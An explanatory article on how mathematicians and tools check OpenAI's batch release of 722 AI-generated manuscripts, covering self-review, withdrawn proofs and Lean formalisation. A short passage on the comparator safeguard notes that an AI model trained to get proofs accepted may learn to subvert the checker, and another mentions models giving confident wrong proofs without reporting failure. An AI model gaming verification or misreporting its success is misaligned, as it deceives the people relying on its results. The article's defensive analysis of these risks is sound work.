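# Who checks AI-generated research results when a laboratory releases hundreds at once

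## The release of October 2026 and what there is to check

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model that it had not released to the public. OpenAI sorted them into 372 result families, each containing a main result and its companions, consequences or alternative proofs. The subjects include number theory, topology and theoretical computer science, and some of the problems had gone unsolved for decades. This was a batch release, meaning that one laboratory published many machine-generated results at once. Mathematicians have long-standing ways of checking new theorems, but they developed them for papers that arrive one at a time, from people who can explain them.

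The manuscripts are in a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. OpenAI controls the repository and sets the rules for revising and citing the papers, though it wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the research community. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

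OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 families amount to roughly 9% of what it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a digest that appeared four days after the release, reports that by OpenAI's own count the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or one for every seventeen problems posed.

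For part of the collection, OpenAI also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalisation. By 8 October, 300 main results had been formalised, out of the 719 manuscripts that remained after OpenAI withdrew three (about 42%), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. In the file that introduces the repository, OpenAI cautioned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors and that the state of verification varied from result to result, as Chen (2026) noted the next day in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

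The release followed a month of controversy. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A swarm of 10,000 agents produced the solution at a cost of millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denied. On 21 September, OpenAI said it had resolved over 100 open problems but gave no details. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked other mathematicians how a laboratory should handle such a situation. It received more than 600 replies and published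 recommendations a week before the manuscripts came out.

### How mathematicians normally accept a result

Mathematicians settle what is true by consensus, and new work joins the accepted literature after experts have reviewed it, as the mathematician Melissa Lee explains in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). No office certifies theorems, and the consensus forms in stages.

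AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. The authors therefore make the first check, before anybody else has seen the paper, and their reputations are at stake. They then post a preprint, a public version that specialists can read straight away, and submit the paper to a journal.

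The journal sends a paper to referees, experts who judge whether it is correct, new and worth publishing. A referee who gets stuck can send a question through the editor to the authors, who must answer it or repair the proof. Refereeing a long technical paper can take years. Meanwhile, if the result is important, the authors travel and give talks, where colleagues can interrupt them.

The last stage has no end date. Other mathematicians use the theorem, adapt its method, or try to extend it, and mistakes that a referee missed tend to surface when someone relies on the faulty step. Mathematicians' confidence in an old theorem comes much more from this long use than from the two or three people who refereed it.

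### What a batch release leaves out

The largest gap is at the start, because most of the 722 manuscripts had no author as the norm defines one, somebody who understood the proof and would answer for it. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs yet, and that the race to understand them had only begun. A reader who gets stuck on one of these manuscripts therefore has nobody to write to, and cannot ask the model because outsiders have no access to it. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

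Readers have turned to public AI models in place of an author, with mixed success. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent years on one of the problems, asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two basic properties of a construction in the manuscript, and Astra assembled them from claims spread throughout the paper. Lee, by contrast, reports in Information Age that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination", though a chatbot's offhand verdict is poor evidence against a proof.

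Anyone can download the files, as with ordinary preprints, but the writing has drawn complaints. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, had it come to a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin". *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), which takes up one of the release's main results, contains the harsher estimate that most of the 722 would earn a desk reject, meaning that an editor would turn them down without consulting a referee. These complaints don't show that a proof is wrong, but a referee can't vouch for an argument that he or she can't follow.

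No journal had refereed the manuscripts when they appeared, and nobody could give talks on them. OpenAI promised money for workshops and conferences on major AI results, which may eventually prepare people to give such talks.

Later use, however, started at once, before the stages that normally precede it. Some results in the release already relied on others. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October, so a referee who approved all 62 pages would still not know whether the theorem holds.

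### Six questions in one

When people ask whether somebody has checked a result, they may mean any of these:

1. Is the argument valid, with each step following from what came before?
2. Does it prove the stated theorem? A valid argument can establish something weaker than its title promises. For a Lean proof the matter is one of statement fidelity: whether the formal statement that the computer checked says the same as the theorem in the paper.
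3. Is the theorem new, or did somebody publish it earlier, perhaps in other terms?
4. Does the paper credit the earlier ideas on which it draws?
5. Does the result matter to anyone working in the field?
6. Does any person understand why it is true?

In ordinary practice these questions are usually answered together. An author who can take responsibility for a proof has usually answered the first two and the last, and a good referee considers the whole list in one reading. A computer check answers only the first. The day after the release, Scientific American reported, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, that results verified in Lean are all but certain to be correct, but that mathematicians will need months to find out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly recombine existing techniques.

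### One manuscript, several answers

The best-known manuscript in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* where it equals 0, govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when the manuscript appeared, is that all of these zeros have real part 1/2. The much weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that none has a real part greater than some fixed number *B* below 1. Earlier theorems ruled out zeros only within a margin at the edge of the strip that narrows as the imaginary part of *s* grows.

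The 199-page manuscript gives *B* = 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, this bound rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

The 7/8 theorem is proved. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues point to an outside replication of the check. They also warn that, for the release as a whole, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. That worry is small for the 7/8 theorem, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users build on.

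The Lean proof does not cover the whole paper. In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, the number theorist Liu (2026) reports, citing the repository's scope note, that the formalisation covers the 7/8 statements for the zeta function and two related families of functions, but not the applications later in the manuscript. A reader who sees only the word "formalised" beside the manuscript's title will not know which theorems the Lean proof covers.

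The theorem is new, since nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width before, but most of the ideas are old. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and the result relies in part on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University pioneered. People who know the literature have to judge whether the manuscript properly credits Dunn, Radziwiłł and others, because the Lean proof doesn't check attribution.

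There is little dispute that the theorem is important. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the implications are "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker statement. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would receive a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with no questions asked. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the theorem, since it removes the element of chance from some algorithms whose randomised versions are already fast.

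Number theorists were beginning to understand the proof by 19 October, and Quanta Magazine noted that, unlike other recent AI proofs, it was one human experts had made sense of. Those experts had advantages that readers of other manuscripts lack, because the problem was famous enough to draw specialists immediately and two of those specialists had invented some of the tools.

Liu's paper, dated four days after the release, analyses the argument in a way that would once have settled the point. The 7/8 comes from the formula *B* = 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ measures the combined length of certain prime factors selected in the proof. The manuscript uses ℓ = 1/6, which Liu calls a convenient choice. A slightly larger ℓ lowers the bound, until other error terms become too big. Liu adjusted ℓ and two other parameters to lower *B* to about 0.874957, proved that no choice of parameters within the same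 system of estimates does better, and formalised the new bounds in Lean.

The improvement is tiny, but finding it required knowing where the 7/8 came from. Liu acknowledges help from OpenAI's Codex with the drafting and the search for better bounds, and from Anthropic's Claude with auditing. When only people could extend a proof, an extension showed that a person had understood it, but it is weaker evidence of that now that AI can help.

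Other mathematicians began using the result just as quickly. The bibliography of *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four more follow-up papers from October, one with its own Lean formalisation. Papers can use the result in this way without checking it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), which concerns a number that equals zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, explicitly assumes the 7/8 theorem. The paper states that neither the proof nor its formalisation had been examined for the purpose, and its own theorem is worded so that it still holds if the manuscript is wrong. Citing the result this way is careful, but it adds no evidence that the result is right.

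The answers are different for the manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz was trying to read. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method. It too is proved, with a Lean certificate, and nobody doubts that it matters. But Moshkovitz described the paper as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", in messages that her husband, Aaronson, published the next day. The proof uses a strange new code that is constructed recursively, relies on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results do not block it, and cites papers that are often irrelevant. Moshkovitz is one of the people best placed to understand the proof, and after an evening with it she still thought that a more natural one might exist.

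## What the laboratory checked, and the errors it missed

Only OpenAI could have checked the manuscripts before it published them on 6 October, and it had little time. It began training the model on 28 August, according to its statement of 21 September 2026, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. To read all 722 manuscripts in the 39 days before publication, its mathematicians would have had to finish 18 or 19 a day from the first day of training, before the model had produced any. OpenAI wrote in the same statement that the pace of the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians.

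The repository's folder names contain dates, some of them very late. The folder for the 7/8 theorem is dated 30 September, and the one for the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated the day of the release. If the dates mark the last revision, earlier drafts may have existed for weeks, but nobody can have spent more than a few hours on the final text of the Hilbert manuscript before it went public.

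### Selection, formalisation and reading

OpenAI's first check separated the 372 problems with published results from the roughly 3,600 others it had given the model. Its announcement does not explain how, a serious omission because language models have tended not to report when they have failed to solve a problem. In February 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems, themselves tried the problems on AI models. The models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, as Howlett reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026).

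If the October model behaved at all like that, it produced thousands of finished-looking proofs that were wrong, and a human or machine grader threw them out. Alternatively, the model may have learned to detect its own failed proofs, in which case OpenAI was relying on the model to check its own work. In both cases, readers of the unformalised manuscripts most need to know how often a wrong proof got through. Leech and colleagues point out that the share of problems solved, about 9%, is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Harder problems or a stricter filter could explain the drop.

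Formalisation was the strongest check OpenAI applied, but the company had not finished it by the day of the release. It promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so it published many manuscripts before it had finished checking them.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention anyone reading the proofs. It describes the company's consultations with AGMAI as advice on how to release results, not as a review of the proofs. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company did not yet understand many of the results.

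A person can verify a proof without understanding it by confirming that each line follows from the ones before. This is slow, and it leaves out the methods experts usually use to find mistakes. An expert who understands an argument can test it on an example where the answer is already known, or ask whether the same method would also prove something false. If it would, the proof must contain an error, even if the expert hasn't yet found the faulty line. Moshkovitz was asking for something of this kind when she complained that the Unique Games manuscript doesn't explain why known impossibility results fail to block its proof.

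Outsiders have examined the manuscript on the 7/8 theorem most closely, and the theorem held up. But this is only weak evidence about the manuscripts that came from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, the theorem did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more computing than the average result.

### The first corrections

The first known failure was *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, a manuscript on a case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like the Navier–Stokes problem, carries a million-dollar prize. The conjecture says, roughly, that certain features of a geometric space always come from smaller spaces inside it defined by polynomial equations. Abelian eightfolds are higher-dimensional relatives of the surface of a doughnut. Weil classes are features of such spaces that mathematicians have long regarded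 as a likely place for the conjecture to fail. The manuscript was supposed to show that the conjecture holds for Weil classes on one family of eightfolds.

The argument relied on a cancellation, but the manuscript contained a sign error. In the simplest argument of this kind, two quantities have the same size and opposite signs, so their sum, *a* − *a*, is zero and an unwanted term drops out of the calculation. If a sign is wrong, the true sum may be *a* + *a*, which leaves the unwanted term in place and twice as large. Everything deduced from the term's absence is then unsupported, although the theorem may still be true.

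The same error invalidated a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing all three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A complete Lean proof cannot have covered the faulty step, because Lean would have rejected that step.

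Sign errors are among the most common mistakes in long calculations, including those by human mathematicians. The manuscript's folder is dated 18 September, so OpenAI had 18 days to find this one before the release. It is not clear who noticed it. If an outside reader did, outside review caught in a day what the company had missed for more than two weeks. If OpenAI's own staff or models did, the company was able to find the error but published before it had finished checking.

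OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and updated the references in 13. It keeps a public history of changes in the repository. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired 17 manuscripts, about 2.4% of the collection. Leech and colleagues, who report the 14 repairs, add that this is normal in frontier mathematics, which seems right. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it.

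The 2.4% figure counts only errors that somebody had found within four days, so it isn't the share of manuscripts with errors. The number of manuscripts that anybody had read carefully by then is missing. Seventeen corrections would be reassuring if specialists had worked through 400 manuscripts, but would suggest that a large part of the collection needs repair if they had worked through only 40. Some of the corrections may also have been trivial, because a count of revised files doesn't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a gap in the main argument.

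### OpenAI's grading of itself in February

First Proof gives a cleaner test of OpenAI's judgement because the mathematicians who set its ten problems had already solved them all. The eleven setters, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, issued the challenge on 5 February 2026 and kept their solutions encrypted until 14 February. Each problem was a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, of the sort a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. The setters did not allow human mathematical help.

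OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and described the procedure a week later in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After showing some proofs to experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that this "fast sprint" was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

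OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of the ten "have a high chance of being correct". By the time Howlett's report appeared that day, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February OpenAI accepted that its proof for problem 2, which it had thought likely to be correct, was wrong, citing the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community. After hearing from experts, it still thought that at least five attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably right. Several others remained under review.

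OpenAI picked out six proofs as probably correct, and within a week outsiders showed that one of them was wrong. If "a high chance" meant 90% for each proof, the chance that at least one of the six would fail was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, so a single failure is no sign that OpenAI was overconfident. Many other entrants did far worse. Howlett described the bulk of the submissions as "a lot of very convincing nonsense".

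If a company applies a standard that is adequate for one paper to a large batch, the batch will almost certainly contain false results. The October release contained more than 400 manuscripts without a formalised main result. Even if OpenAI had been entitled to 99% confidence in each of them, it should have expected about four to be wrong, and the chance that all were right would have been below 2%. Nobody could tell from that confidence level which ones were wrong.

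The February model was much weaker than the one behind the October release, so its failure rate is a poor guide to the later manuscripts, but comparing the working conditions is more useful. In February OpenAI had ten problems and feedback from experts, and the correct solutions became public on the day it posted its attempts. In October it had hundreds of results on open problems, with no answer key, and most of them came from one prompt with no further human involvement. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported in June that the First Proof organisers had held a second round with ten problems and four AI teams.

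### Whether a laboratory's word is enough

People disagree about whether others can rely on a laboratory's own checks alone. The argument against relying on them alone is that a laboratory that publishes hundreds of results at once doesn't understand many of them, so its staff cannot vouch for the proofs. If it uses AI models to check instead, they are likely to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proofs. The laboratory also gains from announcing solved problems, which may sway its judgement in doubtful cases. And because the manuscripts build on one another, one undetected error can invalidate several results. On this argument, a laboratory that checks alone will publish false results, and more results will come to depend on them until somebody else finds the errors.

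OpenAI has largely conceded the point about understanding, and the range of subjects makes it hard to see how things could be otherwise. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside catalogue of the release's theoretical computer science and some neighbouring fields, lists 103 result families. They include a faster way to multiply matrices, a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane, and an algorithm for scheduling jobs on three machines. A specialist in one of these would be a beginner in the others. In February, OpenAI's staff were especially pleased when the model solved problems 4 and 6 because many of them knew the fields involved, but there can't be many such fields in a collection that covers most of mathematics.

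However, a laboratory can verify results it does not understand. The spokesperson's admission has no bearing on whether the proofs of the formalised theorems are valid, but it matters for the unformalised manuscripts. OpenAI could hire specialists in each field to provide the understanding it lacks. It would need a great many of them, though, and if they were free to publish what they found, the laboratory would no longer be the only checker.

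The more blind spots two checkers share, the less the second one adds. Suppose a checker catches 90 of 100 wrong proofs. A second checker that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would catch nine of the remaining ten. One with exactly the same weaknesses would catch none, and both checkers would have approved ten wrong proofs. Two models from one company probably fall in between, since they are likely to share training data and methods.

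There is little direct evidence that a company's models share blind spots. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its First Proof attempts, and one of the six proofs it favoured was wrong, but OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's assessment of that proof. Models can also reject correct results, as when GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one of the October results as a hallucination. A laboratory could address shared blind spots without outside help. The best way is to use Lean, because its checks don't depend on a language model's judgement. A weaker way is to use another company's model, as Liu did in having Claude audit a paper drafted with the help of Codex. Shared blind spots are therefore more a reason to distrust informal proofs approved only by the same company's models than a reason to distrust laboratories in general.

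OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it sells AI models and said in its October announcement that it was working to release the one that wrote the manuscripts. It is harder to show that this interest has distorted its judgement of correctness. The clearest examples concern how it has described results. In August it announced ten results from its Astra model, each on what it called a "long-standing open problem", and experts contradicted its claim that there had been no earlier progress, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Companies also choose what to show. The Washington Post found that many mathematicians see AI companies trumpet successes, while the same tools perform unevenly when the mathematicians use them. However, OpenAI publicly took back its claim about problem 2 within six days, and it published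 how many problems the October model had attempted, mostly without success.

Human authors also want their theorems to be true, which is one reason journals send papers to somebody else. In a batch release, a single error does less damage to the author's reputation. A mathematician who publishes two papers a year and has to withdraw one loses a good deal of reputation. A company that publishes results on 372 problems can withdraw several and still have a remarkable collection, so it has less reason to spend a month on any particular proof. Errors still do the company some harm, though. Retraction Watch, which usually covers misconduct and error in journals, reported the three withdrawals within two days.

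The sign error removed three manuscripts, which confirms that mistakes spread. A result is more likely to fail when it depends on more unformalised manuscripts. Suppose that each manuscript has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem rests on two other unformalised manuscripts, so it holds only if all three proofs do. The chance of that is 0.95³, or about 86%. Relying on the other two therefore raises the theorem's chance of failure from 5% to about 14%.

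Links between manuscripts do not always add risk. If one proof of a theorem fails, the theorem still stands if its result family contains another proof. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the 7/8 theorem, and any that use only the formalised statements rest on sound results there. Checkers, whether OpenAI staff or outsiders, can also use the links to decide where to start, since an hour spent on a proof that five others need is more useful than an hour on a proof that stands alone.

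These considerations make a strong case against relying on OpenAI alone to check the unformalised manuscripts. The case against relying on it for the validity of formalised proofs is much weaker, because other people can run those proofs through Lean themselves. The argument rests mainly on the lack of understanding and the large number of results, so it would stand even if OpenAI had no commercial interest. OpenAI came close to the same conclusion in February, when it wrote that for problems like those in First Proof "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

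### Labels and quick corrections

The best defence of OpenAI is that it never asked anyone to take its word. Its repository carried a warning about the unformalised results from the start. When an error came to light, OpenAI withdrew the affected papers within a day and recorded the change publicly. A journal can take months to retract a paper, and some authors never admit a mistake. On this view, the release was a very large set of preprints, which nobody expects to be free of errors. Keeping the manuscripts back until somebody had read them all would also have deprived mathematicians of hundreds of correct results to avoid releasing a few wrong ones.

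Much of this is fair. The warning was plain, and a reader who ignored it and built on an unformalised theorem could not claim to have been misled. The quick withdrawals also saved other mathematicians from spending weeks on a proof that had already failed.

But the labels carry less information than they seem to. It is useful to know whether a manuscript has a Lean proof, but an expert may have gone through one unformalised manuscript line by line while no person has opened another, and both carry the same general warning. A label may also cover too much, as with the 7/8 manuscript. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the badge for a Lean proof applies to a whole family of papers, and the 103 families contain 188 papers.

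OpenAI responded within a day to an error that somebody had already found. How long an error goes unnoticed depends on who is reading, and readers go first to famous problems and to fields with many specialists. A wrong proof in a little-read area of combinatorics could stay in the repository for years under the same general warning, even if OpenAI acts promptly once it learns of the mistake.

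## What a computer-checked proof settles

Finding a proof can take any amount of insight or luck, but checking one in Lean is mechanical.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof begins with definitions. Someone has to define a prime number or a zeta function in code, using simpler notions that are already defined. Mathlib supplies about two million lines of such definitions and theorems about them. The author then writes the formal statement, which expresses the new theorem using those definitions, and finally the proof. Most authors write the proof as a series of short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or argue by induction. Lean expands the commands into a proof term, a single expression that contains every logical step.

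Lean treats a statement as a type, just as other programming languages treat "whole number" as a type, and it treats a proof as an object of that type. Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. The proof term for the whole statement is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its halves. Lean works out that the function returns a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. This matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. Without the swap, the types would differ and Lean would reject it. The proof term for a research theorem is far longer, but Lean checks it the same way.

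A part of Lean called the kernel makes this comparison. Lean's designers kept it small and separate from the tools that help people write proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that anyone can therefore extract a proof term and verify it without trusting those tools. The reader does not need to trust the author either, because the check does not depend on the author's reputation, motives or understanding.

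A bug in the kernel could still let a false theorem through. Lean has had at least one such bug and could well have more, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. One remedy is to run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else, because a false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel is unlikely to get past another with different code. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official checker for Lean 4. The alternative checker can verify all of Mathlib but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one.

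The kernel also starts from axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third governs how Lean merges objects that count as equivalent. An author can add more, and the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* cautions that a false one undermines every proof that relies on it. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean implements this as an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything".

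Lean records which axioms each theorem depends on, and a one-line command prints the list. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no missing steps and no added assumptions. The list also shows whether the proof used Lean's compiler for a calculation, in which case the reader has to trust much more code than the kernel.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of this shows whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Two of Lean's conventions show how the meanings can differ. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division must always give a value, so 1/0 = 0. These conventions change what a formula means, but they don't lead to a contradiction, because the usual rules of arithmetic come with conditions. For real numbers, for instance, Lean's rule that (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a*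 applies only when *b* isn't zero.

Suppose a paper describes two ways of counting some objects, which give the natural numbers *a*(*n*) and *b*(*n*), and its theorem is that the two counts always agree. In ordinary algebra this is the same as saying that their difference is zero, so somebody might formalise it like this:

```
theorem counts_agree (n : ℕ) : a n - b n = 0
```

The formal statement is true whenever *a*(*n*) is less than or equal to *b*(*n*), so it holds when *a*(*n*) is 2 and *b*(*n*) is 3, even though the counts disagree. A Lean proof of it would establish only that the first count never exceeds the second, which is half of the paper's claim. The paper's theorem could even be false for every *n*. If *a*(*n*) is *n* and *b*(*n*) is *n* + 1, the counts are never equal, but Lean will still accept a proof that their difference is always 0. The kernel is working correctly and the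 list of axioms shows no problem, so only a person who reads the statement and knows Lean's convention for subtraction will see that it should have been `a n = b n`.

Division can weaken a theorem in a similar way. If a paper shows that a cost *c* never exceeds a budget *b*, a formaliser might write this as *c*/*b* ≤ 1. When the budget is zero, Lean evaluates the fraction as 0, and the inequality holds however large the cost is.

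Mistakes that make a formal statement too strong are usually easier to catch than those that make it too weak. Xena gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would alert the author, whereas a statement that is too weak can be proved without revealing the mistake.

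With a counterexample, the danger is instead that the formal version of the conjecture is stronger than the one people believed. A model asked to refute the misstated version of Fermat's theorem would do so immediately by setting all three variables to zero, and Lean would certify the refutation. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, and a reader has to check each of them for this error.

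The amount of code to read varies widely. The 7/8 theorem takes nine lines, while a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib, according to the Xena blog. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its formal statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions.

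The author adds that the best evidence for that statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If a faulty definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if the definitions made the list too long, the claim that every simple group is on it would be easier to prove.

### The safeguards AGMAI asked for

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks laboratories to formalise their proofs as far as possible. To help other people interpret the result, it also asks them to supply a challenge file, a formalization.yaml file and, where the work is incomplete, a plain statement of its status.

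A challenge file contains the formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The laboratory supplies the proof in a separate solution file, and a program called comparator checks the two files against each other. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where hostile code can do no harm. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again. Users can add a second kernel.

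These precautions guard against cheating as well as accidents. Code can interfere with Lean, for instance by adding a theorem to Lean's records that the kernel never checked, or by changing how Lean interprets the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for both. A model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to get around the check, even if nobody intended it to cheat.

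Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file is right. If the challenge contained the faulty line about the two counts, comparator would accept a proof of it. Challenges that leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in are even riskier. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge that requires an answer equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. The laboratory normally writes both files, and when it does, an outsider can't rely much on the result without reading the challenge.

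The second safeguard is formalization.yaml, a short text file that shows readers where to look. In Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model submission for the Palomar registry of Lean proofs, the file records who and what produced the proof, how faithful the formal statement is, and who has reviewed it. OpenAI included such a file with ten results it released in August. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's formalization.yaml listed twelve main statements, the file containing each one, and the axioms used, so a reader could check the translation of those statements without going through all 249 pages of the papers.

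The August file also described the review as "agent-reviewed", so readers could see that human peer review had not begun. Such an entry is only a declaration, and its value depends on somebody following it up. In *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, loefflerd proposes a stricter label that would require an independent Lean expert, named personally or through an established body, to judge the code satisfactory.

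The third safeguard deals with partial work. AGMAI's example is a proof that the laboratory has formalised "modulo standard results", meaning that Lean checked the new argument but assumed some accepted theorems from the literature without checking them. This is often sensible, since formalising a textbook theorem could delay a new result for months. But the reader needs to know which theorems the author assumed. Those declared as axioms appear in Lean's list of axioms, but those written into the theorem as hypotheses ("assuming A and B, then C") appear only in the theorem's statement.

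### How much of the October release has a Lean proof

Published figures for the share of manuscripts whose main results were checked in Lean range from 22% to 45%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that Lean had checked 162 of the 722 manuscripts at launch, or 22%. The figure of 300 out of 719, or 42%, dates from a day or two later. If both figures count the same thing, OpenAI added Lean proofs for 138 manuscripts in that time, and many of those proofs were probably close to completion when the manuscripts came out.

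However, the counts may use different units, because one formal theorem can apply to several manuscripts in a result family. The repository's README, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, does not resolve this. It states only that some of the manuscripts have no Lean formalisation.

Around 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, had some Lean code as of 12 November, according to the latest figures from Xena. According to the same post, 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 whose main theorem Lean may have checked, fewer than the 300 main results reported in October, although OpenAI had promised to keep adding proofs. The totals alone don't show whether the October figure counted two manuscripts separately when they shared a theorem, or perhaps included code that covered only part of a paper.

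### Comparing the formal statements with the papers

Those 38 cases are the most useful finding so far about statement fidelity across the release. One is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The paper contains a proof of the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and points out that OpenAI never presented the code as a proof of the main theorem. The corollary's statement is in OpenAI's folder of comparator challenges, so a reader could run comparator, see it succeed, and wrongly conclude that it had verified Lech's conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

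To remedy this, AGMAI suggested supplying machine-readable data that links each theorem in a paper to its formal counterpart. With that data, a reader could find the 38 gaps in minutes.

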